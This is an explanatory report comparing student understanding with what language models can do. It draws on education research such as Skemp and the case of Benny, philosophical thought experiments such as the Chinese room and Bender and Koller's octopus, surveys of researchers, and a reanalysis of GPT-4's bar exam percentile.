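# Whether AI systems understand a subject as a student does, and what that means for claims about their abilities

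## What it means for a student to understand a subject

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Such models now pass exams written for students and have proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades. People still disagree about whether the models understand these subjects. They usually compare the models with human learners, so it helps to know what teachers and education researchers mean when they say a student understands something, and how they find out.

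In this report, a student understands a subject when they grasp how its facts and ideas depend on one another. They show this by explaining those facts and ideas and using them in new cases. Philosophers disagree about what else understanding requires.

### Recall, skill and understanding

A student who can state that the area of a rectangle is length times width has recalled a fact, and one who can calculate areas from pairs of numbers has a procedural skill. Neither needs to understand why multiplying the sides gives the area. Exam writers have long distinguished between recall, procedural skill and understanding, often using Bloom's taxonomy, a 1956 scheme that classifies questions by what they require of the student. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) applied a version of it to 8,453 course questions in *Exploring the Cognitive Knowledge Structure of Large Language Models*. In their version,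 "remember" questions require the student to identify something, "understand" questions to translate or explain it, and "apply" questions to carry out a method or prove a result.

"Understand" has two meanings in the classroom, which Skemp (1976) called relational and instrumental in *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*. Relational understanding is knowing both what to do and why. Instrumental understanding is having a rule and being able to use it. Skemp had not regarded the latter as understanding until he noticed how many pupils and teachers meant this by the word. For example, a child who has missed the lesson on area is told to multiply length by breadth and gets a page of answers right. He would object if anyone told him he didn't understand.

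The difference between understanding a rule and only knowing how to apply it becomes clear when the question changes. A trainee teacher asked a class for the area of a field 20 centimetres by 15 yards. The students said 300 square centimetres, and when the teacher asked why not square yards, they replied, "Because area is always in square centimetres."

Skemp compared the two kinds of knowledge to two ways of knowing a town. A visitor may learn a few fixed routes, such as the one from the lodging to the office, and each works until the visitor takes a wrong turn. Someone with a mental map of the town can work out a route between any two points and recover from a mistake. But a person watching the visitor walk from A to B could not tell which kind of knowledge the visitor was using, and Skemp thought examiners had the same difficulty with written answers. He also granted that rules are quicker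 to learn and often more reliable, and that people who know the reasons still work by rule much of the time. McCloskey, who wrote a Penn State course for teachers, says Skemp's two terms have largely dropped out of use, but she still assigns his article for the contrast it draws.

### Benny

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a twelve-year-old who had progressed far by following fixed procedures. Since second grade, Benny had used Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), an American programme in which each child worked alone through a sequence of exercises and tests. His teacher regarded him as one of her best pupils in mathematics.

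Benny turned fractions into decimals by adding the top and bottom numbers and putting a decimal point in the result, so 2/10 became 1.2 and 5/10 became 1.5. Both 4/11 and 11/4 also became 1.5, which did not bother him. His rule for calculating with decimals is more instructive because it is half right. He treated the digits as whole numbers, did the calculation, counted the decimal places in the question, and put that many in the answer.

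| Problem | Digits as whole numbers | Places counted | Benny's rule gives | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .2 × .3 × .4 | 24 | 3 | .024 | .024 |
| 8 × .4 | 32 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| .3 + .4 | 7 | 2 | .07 | .7 |
| .44 + .44 | 88 | 4 | .0088 | .88 |
| 157.5 + 145.5 | 3030 | 2 | 30.30 | 303.0 |

Counting the decimal places in both numbers and putting that many in the answer is the standard method for multiplication. It works because tenths times tenths are hundredths. Tenths plus tenths are still tenths, so the same rule gives wrong answers in addition. A page of multiplication exercises could not have shown that Benny didn't know why the method works. Skemp met a boy who applied the same rule to division and got 0.08 for 4.8 ÷ 0.6 instead of 8.

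Benny's marks hid all this for several reasons. He needed only 80 to 85 percent to pass a test. An aide quickly checked his answers against a key and returned the work to him, so his teacher heard about a difficulty only if he raised it. Many exercises asked him to fill in blanks after a model answer, which he did by looking for the pattern. When he fell short of the pass mark, he studied the correct answers and changed his own to fit. He had correctly noticed that the key listed only one form of each answer, and that the aide would reject 2/4 where the key had 1/2. He said that finding the listed form was "like a wild goose chase." But he took this to mean that his other rejected answers were also correct and merely in the wrong form.

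Erlwanger uncovered the rules by asking Benny how he decided where the point went, which the programme never did. Removing them was harder. Erlwanger visited twice a week for eight weeks, mostly for remedial work. In another interview five weeks later, Benny now converted 29/10 and 8/100 correctly, but he still gave .07 for .3 + .4. He gave .7 for 3/10 + 4/10 and maintained that both answers were right, because the fractions had no decimals in them. Measurement did shake his confidence, because his rule gave 30.30 for his and his friend's combined height, which he knew was 303.0 cm.

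The study covers only one boy, so it cannot show how common such cases are, but education researchers have relied on it heavily. Leatham and Winiecke (2014), in *The case of the Case of Benny*, traced 311 citations of the study and found that a quarter used it to argue that correct answers do not imply understanding. They add that some citations get the details wrong or generalise too far. The safe conclusion is that a child can stay near the top of a class using rules like these, provided that the tests check only answers.

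### Signs that researchers accept

To judge understanding, teachers look most directly for transfer, which is the use of what one learned in one setting to solve a problem in a different one. Kortemeyer (2025), in *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, describes an example from introductory physics. A woman stands on a scale in a lift, and a cable pulls the lift upward with a known tension. The student works out what the scale reads, then what it would read on the Moon with the same tension. Students who put numbers into formulas from the start do the whole calculation again. A student who works in symbols finds that the reading equals the tension multiplied by the woman's share of the total mass. Gravity cancels out, so the reading is the same on the Moon.

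Explaining a subject in one's own words is a second sign of understanding, but a weaker one than it seems, because the student may have memorised the explanation. An examiner can make this less likely by asking for an explanation suited to a particular audience. *Does GPT Really Get It?* (Reid and Vempala, 2024) asks for an account of Euclid's algorithm, a method of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, that would suit a pupil who struggles with algebra and with remainders. A paragraph recalled from a textbook will probably not suit that pupil. A fluent explanation can also be wrong. Benny explained his rules readily and to his own satisfaction, so an examiner has to check that the explanation is true and that it agrees with what the student does elsewhere.

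The third sign is how a person's knowledge is organized. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 mechanics problems on cards to eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. They asked the students to group the problems by how they would solve them, without using pencil and paper. The doctoral students made 8.4 groups on average and took 18 minutes, while the undergraduates made 8.6 and took 12, but they grouped the problems on a different basis. All eight undergraduates put together two problems about rotating discs, and seven paired two problems about blocks on an inclined plane. The doctoral students paired problems that looked nothing alike but could be solved with the same law, such as conservation of energy.

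A follow-up study tested this interpretation with 20 problems in which similar-looking situations could involve different principles. A spring, for example, might appear in a question about forces or in one about energy. The researchers also included two problems that were worded in terms of energy but depended mainly on conservation of momentum. A novice sorted the problems by the objects in them and labelled these two "Conservation of Energy". A physics professor sorted by physical law and matched the researchers' classification on all but one problem. A fourth-year physics student fell in between, with groups such as "force problems that involve springs".

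The card-sorting studies had very few participants, and the follow-up reports results for individual sorters. *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task (2016)* cites the small sample as a reason to repeat the exercise with large classes, and Kortemeyer, who has worked on replications, calls the method notoriously difficult to reproduce. The general finding is still the standard reference on how experts and novices differ, but card sorting deserves less confidence as a test of any one person.

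### Why a short exam works for people

No exam covers a whole subject, but a score can still indicate how well a student knows it. Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, explains why with the example of an employer who wants interns with large vocabularies. A typical adolescent knows far too many words to test, so the employer picks 40 of middling difficulty, such as "feckless" and "minuscule". These words matter only as a sample, which the employer uses to estimate an applicant's knowledge of the words that weren't tested.

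Koretz then supposes that someone gets hold of the list and briefly teaches every applicant those 40 words before the test. The applicants really do know the words now, and nothing is wrong with the test, but the scores are no longer a good measure of anyone's vocabulary.

An examiner who infers understanding from correct answers is making an assumption about how the candidate came to know them. With people the assumption is usually reasonable. A person who knows "feckless" has probably learned it through reading, along with thousands of other words, and few people could memorise the answers to every question an examiner might ask. Human errors also tend to follow familiar patterns, so a good examiner can choose questions that reveal them. Some researchers have formalised this idea by defining a keystone set as a smallest set of questions about a concept that no human who misunderstands it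 would answer entirely correctly.

Test makers use people to check the assumptions behind an exam. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that test makers calibrate an exam on a particular human population, and that even among humans one would not give the SAT, an American university entrance test, to young children. We need separate evidence to tell whether the same exam has construct validity for a language model, meaning that it measures what its makers claim it measures.

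### How a language model comes to answer

Training begins with a very large body of text, which developers split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is near 0. The training software then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the error slightly smaller. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

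Training favours any method that helps the network predict the next token. If the text reads "the greatest common divisor of 24 and 15 is", the network can lower its error by storing that sentence or by developing an internal process that also works for other pairs of numbers. One has to examine the particular model and topic to learn which happened.

Developers next train the model with example answers and rewards. Human raters judge the model's replies, or a program checks them, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running the model's code against tests. The training software then adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. A check that covers only the final answer clearly resembles Benny's answer key. The resemblance is limited because developers can use a far greater variety of problems than his worksheets offered, and a bad rule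 will fail on many of them.

Much of this reward training now goes into reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. A model produces one token at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes input for the next token, so it can use the steps as scratch paper. To find the greatest common divisor of 948 and 462, for example, it can write that 948 divided by 462 leaves a remainder of 24, 462 divided by 24 leaves 6, and 24 divided by 6 leaves 0, so the answer is 6.

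A model's answer draws on its weights and on its context, the text it receives with a request. A model can use a textbook chapter in its context to answer questions about that chapter without any change to its weights, which normally stay fixed once training ends. In a 2023 experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, relevant passages from the lectures along with each question, and its average score rose from 0.657 to 0.687. Giving the model these passages was closer to letting a student use the book during an exam than to teaching it the course.

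### Three separate questions

People often confuse three questions about an AI system, though the answers can differ: whether it understands a subject, whether it has student-like understanding, and what it can do. Student-like understanding is acquired, organised and liable to fail in the ways typical of human learners. A capability claim addresses the third question by stating what an AI system can do beyond the tasks in its tests.

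Reid and Vempala rank understanding of an algorithm in five levels. The lowest three require, in turn, an answer, the steps, and the procedure written as code, and a fixed script could supply all of them. A short program that runs Euclid's algorithm, the repeated division shown above, finds greatest common divisors better than any student. But it doesn't understand the algorithm, because it cannot explain why the method works or what would happen if someone altered it.

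Higher on the scale, Reid and Vempala ask which number below 55 makes the algorithm take the most steps when paired with 55, and how the respondent chose it. The answer is 34. Both are consecutive numbers in the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the two before it, so every division except the last has a quotient of 1 and the remainders shrink as slowly as possible. A system that worked this out and explained it would have a fair claim to understand the algorithm. It might still have learned from more worked examples than any student will ever see, and it might make mistakes where no student would.

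Real models give less clear results than a script. In September 2025 Kortemeyer tested GPT-5 Thinking, a new reasoning model from OpenAI, on two of his old first-year physics finals. It scored 27 out of 30 and 25 out of 30. It solved the lift problem in symbols and noted that gravity cancels. Given the 1981 sorting instruction and all 60 exam questions, it grouped them under headings such as forces, energy and optics, which Kortemeyer judged to be unlike a novice's. This is limited evidence that it sorted by principle, because the questions weren't designed so that their wording would suggest the wrong principle, and a sorter could assign many of them to "optics" or "fluids" from the vocabulary alone. When he told the model to act like an undergraduate, its tone became more casual but its method hardly changed. Most of its errors came from misreading circuit diagrams and from optics questions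 that students were supposed to solve by drawing rays with a ruler.

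## Philosophical arguments about what understanding requires

Someone could accept every mark that Kortemeyer gave GPT-5 and still deny that it understands physics. People usually support that denial with three thought experiments. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block each devised one around 1980, when programmers wrote a program's rules by hand. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller devised the third, about language models, in 2020.

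### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to a program from Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but people infer that he didn't. The program gave the same answer using stored information about restaurants. Supporters held that the program literally understood the story, a view Searle called strong AI. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind.

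He imagined running such a program by hand. He sits locked in a room, knowing no Chinese, while people outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing. A rulebook in English tells him which symbols to pass back, and he recognises them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. The argument runs as follows:

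1. A person could run any program by hand, and give the same answers as the computer, without understanding them.
2. The computer has nothing relevant to understanding that this person lacks.
3. So running a program is never enough for understanding.

Because the first premise covers every possible program, better software makes no difference to the argument. Searle agrees that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands French better than German, but he thinks a computer, like his car, has no understanding. His conclusion is about programs, not machines in general. He regards the brain as a machine that understands, and thinks another machine could understand if it had causal powers equivalent to the brain's.

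Defenders of the systems reply reject the second premise. They argue that the man is only one part of the room, while the computer corresponds to the whole room, including the rulebook and the scratch paper. The whole room may understand Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. Everything in the system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

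Searle's answer, that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese, is weaker than it looks. It assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no process running in that person's head can understand it either. But the man would be an odd case, since he could answer questions about the hamburger perfectly in Chinese yet have no idea of the answers in English. Searle accuses his critics of begging the question, but they can fairly say the same of him, because he insists that the Chinese-processing part of the man knows only that one squiggle follows another, which is what they dispute. The thought experiment establishes that whoever carries out the steps need not understand the result, but not that nothing else understands it.

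The argument also has no bearing on what a system can do. Its premise is that the answers are perfect, so no exam result could be evidence for or against the argument.

### The look-up machine

A year later, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argued against defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason, and philosophers now apply his example to understanding too.

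He supposed that a large team, with a very large grant, lists every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one party's replies all make sense. To keep them consistent, the team might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. When the person types again, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth. Block argues from this machine:

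1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, then whatever has that capacity is intelligent.
2. The look-up machine has that capacity.
3. The look-up machine is not intelligent, because the programmers thought of every reply.
4. So intelligence is something more than that capacity, and it depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

He says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster." He compares it with Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant, but they are not evidence that Jones is good at chess. Koretz's job applicants, who had learned the 40 test words in advance, are a milder example of the same problem.

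The best-known objection is the size of the list. Block calculates it himself, estimating that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. If only 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. One conceivable counterexample refutes the claim that intelligence simply *is* the capacity to reply sensibly, whether or not anyone could build the machine.

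That reply works against a definition, but it doesn't show that an actual language model is a look-up machine. A model with a trillion weights has only those numbers in which to store everything, so if it answers a wide range of new questions sensibly, it must be working out many of its answers. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that models memorise some training text word for word, but that their capacity to do so is limited and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. When storage is limited, sensible replies can therefore be good evidence of intelligence, even though they may not amount to intelligence by definition.

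How strongly good answers count as evidence of understanding depends on the range of the questions. Block thought a machine might match real people, who get bored and misread things, with a fairly small list of conversations and some tricks. Similarly, careful sceptics today say that language models fill in answers between memorised examples and do badly on questions unlike any of them. This is a claim about particular models, and people can test it.

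*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even on Block's own account, a system doesn't have to work as people do to be intelligent. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals but whose minds process information quite differently, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. His argument rules out only certain ways of producing answers, and leaves open ways that no student uses.

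### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), asked whether a system could learn what language means from text in the first place. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between forms and the things speakers use them to communicate. They write it as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, and to understand *e* is to recover *i* from it. From these definitions they argue:

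1. Meaning connects form with something outside language.
2. Text by itself contains only form.
3. A learner cannot work out the connection from form alone.
4. So a system that learns only by predicting text cannot learn meaning, however much text it has.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns to predict B's replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it passes as B by replying with a compliment that B often used. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus has no idea what any of this refers to, and Bender and Koller say it would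 fail here.

The octopus story has held up badly as a forecast about systems built from language models. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, a plea for help with a bear similar to the one in their story, and the model produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" A present-day chatbot gives usable advice about bears. Millière and Buckner report that language models now reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

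The argument might still be correct, because developers no longer train models on form alone. Bender and Koller accept that a learner can get meaning from text that comes with photographs or with labels stating which sentences follow from which. They also accept that code can include tests stating the correct output for a given input, and that these tests give a suitably equipped learner "partial grounding". Developers now train many models on images and reward models for writing code that passes tests. By Bender and Koller's own account, the argument doesn't apply to such models.

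The main disagreement is over the third premise. Critics reply that text reflects a great deal of the world's structure because people wrote it in response to the world. The octopus could learn from enough messages that coconuts are heavy, that they crack when they hit rocks, and that a rope can pull but cannot push. It still couldn't recognise a coconut by sight, but recognising things by sight is a small part of most school subjects. Pupils learn about the French Revolution and about atoms mostly from words, and *How important is language for human like intelligence* (2026) argues that human knowledge goes so far beyond personal experience largely because of language. Defenders of the octopus argument can correctly answer that a pupil has already connected many words with things and builds on those connections. But how much of this foundation a learner needs is a factual question, and the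 story assumes an answer.

Mathematics poses a particular problem for the third premise. Bender and Koller say that a system that has learned the meaning of a programming language knows how to execute code in it. By that standard, a model that correctly runs Euclid's algorithm on numbers that were not in its training data has learned what the algorithm means. The algorithm doesn't refer to physical objects, like the coconuts in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, that the model would need to have encountered.

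"Climbing towards NLU", by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, also considers translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, without any example translations. If these became as accurate as systems trained on translations, they write, this would seem to contradict their view that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. But they would then conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If someone responds this way every time a model succeeds, no performance could refute their argument, and we can learn as little about a model's abilities from it as from the Chinese room.

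A cruder argument, common in public debate, is that a language model cannot understand anything because it only predicts the next word. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, because it treats the goal of a model's training as a full description of what the trained model does. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) object to a similar inference in linguistics, which they call the "String Statistics Strawman".

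### What epistemologists mean by understanding

All three disputes depend on what understanding is. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, mostly begin from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts are connected. In a standard example from Duncan Pritchard, a child's house burns down and a parent tells the child that faulty wiring caused it. The child now knows why the house burned down, but can't understand why without some idea of how faulty wiring could start a fire.

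Philosophers have tried to define understanding more exactly than the metaphor of "seeing" does. James Woodward proposed that it consists of being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, such as whether a house would have burned if the power had been off. Philosophers disagree about whether the ideas involved in understanding have to be true, since physicists seem to understand motion better by imagining surfaces without friction.

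Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), illustrate the main division between accounts of understanding with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and gets 83 percent of the test questions right. The other calculates it from the formula *d* = ½*gt*², and gets only 76 percent right because the formula ignores air resistance. On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do, so the first program understands better if this test is the measure. On a model-based account, understanding depends on what is inside the system, so the second program understands better because its formula represents how distance depends on time.

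People who hold either account might also require, for example, that the system acquired its ability in the right way or that it has some conscious experience. Block's machine is a problem for accounts based purely on ability, while the octopus argument adds a requirement about how the system learned. Much of the disagreement about language models arises because people mean different things by "understand".

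### Hills's six abilities

Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), lists six abilities that understanding involves. Suppose that *q* is the reason why *p*. Someone who understands why *p* believes this and also has the six abilities, some of which involve a similar fact *p′* and its reason *q′*. In Hills's view, this person has the relation between the fact and its reason under their control and can use it.

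For example, let *p* be the fact that London is warmer in July than in January. The reason, *q*, is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so in July the northern hemisphere leans towards the Sun, which is then higher in the sky and stays up longer.

| Ability | What a student who understands the seasons can do |
| --- | --- |
| Follow someone else's explanation of why *p* | Follow a teacher who shines a lamp on a tilted globe |
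| Explain why *p* in their own words | Tell a younger child why July is warm |
| Conclude *p* from *q* | Work out from the direction of the tilt that July will be warm in London |
| Conclude *p′* from *q′* | Work out that a planet with an upright axis and a circular orbit has no seasons |
| Given *p*, supply the reason *q* | Explain London's warm July by the tilt and not by the distance to the Sun |
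| Given *p′*, supply the reason *q′* | Explain why Melbourne is warmer in January than in July |

The Earth is farthest from the Sun in early July, yet many students think summer comes when it is nearest. A student with this misconception could confidently explain London's summer, but not why Melbourne has winter at the same time, because both cities are practically the same distance from the Sun.

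A current language model can answer every question in the table, but some of its answers are much better evidence of understanding than others. To find out whether the model follows an explanation, an examiner could give it one with a wrong step, such as placing the lamp on the wrong side of the globe, and ask whether the explanation works. An explanation in the model's own words proves little unless the examiner asks, as Reid and Vempala do, for one that suits a particular pupil. Concluding that July is warm in London proves almost nothing, because the model, like the student, already had that fact. Giving the tilt as the reason is also weak evidence, because it is the stock answer to a very common question.

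The two abilities that involve similar cases are more revealing. An examiner can invent a planet with a strong tilt that comes nearest its star during the northern winter, and ask which hemisphere has the harsher seasons. The answer is the southern one, because its summers come when the planet is near the star and its winters when the planet is far away. For the last ability, the examiner can describe a planet where both hemispheres are warmest at the same time and ask why. The right answer is distance, which is the wrong answer for the Earth, so a student or a model that has memorised "tilt, not distance" will get it wrong. Examiners can keep inventing such planets, so no stored list could cover them all.

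A model that succeeded at all of this would have Hills's six abilities with respect to the seasons. A philosopher could still object that Hills also requires belief, though a teacher would not test for that. Chen and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about whether current AI systems have beliefs.

### Whether understanding has to be conscious

People often have a conscious experience when they understand something, as when a proof suddenly makes sense. Some philosophers think this experience is part of understanding. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier writers tended to dismiss the idea, while some recent ones argue that at least conscious imagining is essential. In their example, someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth can still learn something from seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. Perhaps a being without consciousness could never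 have that kind of understanding.

The feeling of insight is clearly not sufficient for understanding. Benny, the boy with the wrong rules for decimals, was satisfied that they made sense. It is harder to say whether the feeling is necessary. The bowling ball helps people, but that might be because it makes sizes easier to compare, and a system without experience might compare them in another way. People also use much of what they understand, such as the grammar of their own language, without any feeling of insight at the time.

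If consciousness is necessary for understanding, however, then whether a model understands chemistry depends on whether it is conscious, which a chemistry exam cannot show. An unconscious model could have all six of Hills's abilities in every subject without understanding any of those subjects. Teachers have never checked their students for consciousness either; they have assumed it. The model's abilities would be the same whether or not it was conscious, so anyone deciding whether to rely on its chemistry would need the same evidence as before.

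### Who holds which position

Those who deny that language models understand do so for different reasons. Searle's argument applies to every program, while Bender and Koller's applies only to systems that learn from form alone. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that human-level general intelligence in machines is mathematically impossible. They say the human organism is a complex system whose behaviour keeps changing in ways that past data don't reveal, so nobody can obtain an adequate model of it for a computer to run. They also argue that high test scores often reflect contamination, meaning the test questions were in the training data.

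Even if they are right about general intelligence, that tells us little about school subjects. They contrast complex systems with systems that people can describe in explicit equations, and a mechanics course mostly covers the second kind. An AI system also doesn't need to reproduce a human being to understand why a scale in a lift reads as it does. Contamination can't explain a proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before.

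At the other extreme, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), argue that advanced language models have understanding, beliefs, knowledge and intentions. They first defend the claim that models literally do things like answer questions and make suggestions. They then argue from connections between mental states. For example, answering a question is evidence of knowledge, and knowledge involves belief. When critics object that models lack something, such as a body, Cappelen and Dever reply either that models have it or that understanding doesn't require it. They leave consciousness out of their case. The first step is the weak point, since someone who accepts Block's argument will say that the look-up machine also "answers questions", and that we can't tell from this description whether a system understands until we know how it produces its answers.

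*Understanding Understanding* (2024) also relies on performance, but sets a demanding standard. It defines understanding by how an agent answers questions across a whole subject. Nobody can ask all of those questions, so the paper also uses explanations, since a correct explanation of a method in effect answers many similar questions at once. This assumes that whoever explains a method also follows it, and Benny's case gives reason to check that assumption. The paper agrees that there was much the models of the time couldn't be said to understand.

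Others think understanding comes in degrees, so yes or no is the wrong kind of answer. Reid and Vempala, for example, propose a scale for algorithms. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels: having a concept, keeping track of facts about the world, and grasping a principle that unifies many facts. They argue from evidence about internal computations that models can reach all three levels while also relying on cruder methods. On this view, the question should be about a particular model and task, because a model may grasp a principle in arithmetic but rely on word associations elsewhere. Searle would reply that these degrees apply only to things that understand at all.

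Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), suggest that there may be distinct modes of understanding, each suited to different problems. People get by with little data and compact ideas of cause and effect, while language models draw on enormous numbers of statistical correlations. Mitchell still held a similar view in August 2026, when Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reported her argument that AI is an "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms, and that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. This position fits the fact that a model can do very well at a subject without resembling a student. However, it needs some limit, because if any successful method counts as a mode of understanding, then so does a look-up table. The position's defenders have to explain what the alien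 kind of understanding has in common with ours.

### What researchers have said in surveys

In May and June 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced language models, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They counted the 327 respondents who had recently published at least two papers in the field. Fifty-one percent agreed that some model trained only on text, with enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense," and 67 percent agreed when the model also had images or other sensory data. Only 36 percent thought that text-only tests could measure how well a model understands language.

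The even split depends partly on who answered. In the United States, 61 percent of respondents agreed with the first statement, compared with 31 percent in Europe. Fifty-eight percent of men agreed, compared with 37 percent of women. Americans made up 58 percent of respondents but only about 35 percent of the field's main association, so a more representative sample might well have leaned towards no. The statement was also about what some model could do one day. "Understand" was deliberately left undefined, so some of the disagreement is probably about what the word means.

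In a later survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked researchers about intelligence instead. They collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025 from fields including neuroscience and linguistics. Twenty-nine percent agreed that current systems were intelligent. More than 80 percent counted generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as part of intelligence, and for each of the three, between 54 and 59 percent said that current systems lacked it. Respondents who aimed to build intelligent systems were more likely to think that such systems already existed. The two surveys can't establish a trend, because their questions and respondents were different. Both also predate the models now in use.

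### What argument cannot settle

Philosophical argument can show that good answers don't logically guarantee understanding, and that a system needn't work like a human mind to understand. It can't show how a particular model arrives at its answers about the seasons, or how far the model's abilities extend beyond the questions someone has tried. The model may have stored the usual explanations, or it may have something that works like Hills's control over the relation between tilt and temperature. It may also have stored explanations for the Earth and something like Hills's control for invented planets.

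*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* points out that people have asked the same question about animals, infants and patients with brain injuries, none of whom can settle it by philosophical discussion. Mitchell wants to adapt the methods that psychologists use with babies and animals, and cites as a warning Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out correct answers with his hoof, and his owner sincerely believed that he could calculate. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions they didn't know the answers to, Hans began to fail. He had been watching the questioners, who relaxed slightly when he reached the right number.

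## Exam scores and what they show

Clever Hans had a long record of correct answers, and nobody knew what they depended on until Pfungst changed the conditions. Language models have a much longer record. Since 2023, researchers and developers have given them licensing exams, university finals and whole courses, often reporting the results beside human ones as a grade, a pass or a percentile. How much such a result shows depends on which people the model is compared with, and on what else we can expect from a test taker with that score.

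### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers." The exam was the Uniform Bar Examination, which many American states use to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays. GPT-4 scored 298, earning 158 points on the multiple-choice questions and 140 on the essays.

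That score is a comfortable pass. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* put the total at 297 and noted that it beat even Arizona's high pass mark of 273. GPT-4 would still have passed if the graders had scored its essays 20 points too high. The percentile is a separate claim because it depends on who else took the exam.

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to find the source of the 90th-percentile figure. The exam's administrators publish no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. The researchers who gave GPT-4 the exam had mentioned an online percentile chart in a footnote to a draft paper. A chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021,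 for example, 426 of the 710 candidates had taken the exam before. On the latest available July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

July candidates also include people retaking the exam, so Martínez estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-time takers. He assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 287.6, and used New York's pass rate to work out a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 was therefore about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is the 62nd percentile.

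He then removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. Of every 100 first-time candidates, about 31 fail and 69 pass. GPT-4 beat 62 of the 100, but 31 of those had failed, so it beat only 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45 percent. (Martínez's abstract says 48, but his results and this arithmetic give 45.)

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
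| February candidates, mostly repeaters | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. "Better than nine in ten test takers" is true only of the first group, and few readers would have guessed that most of that group had failed the exam before. The figure at the bottom right of the table is the relevant one for judging whether GPT-4 could write like a qualified lawyer. The last two rows are estimates that depend on Martínez's assumptions, and VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers rejected the conclusion of his first draft.

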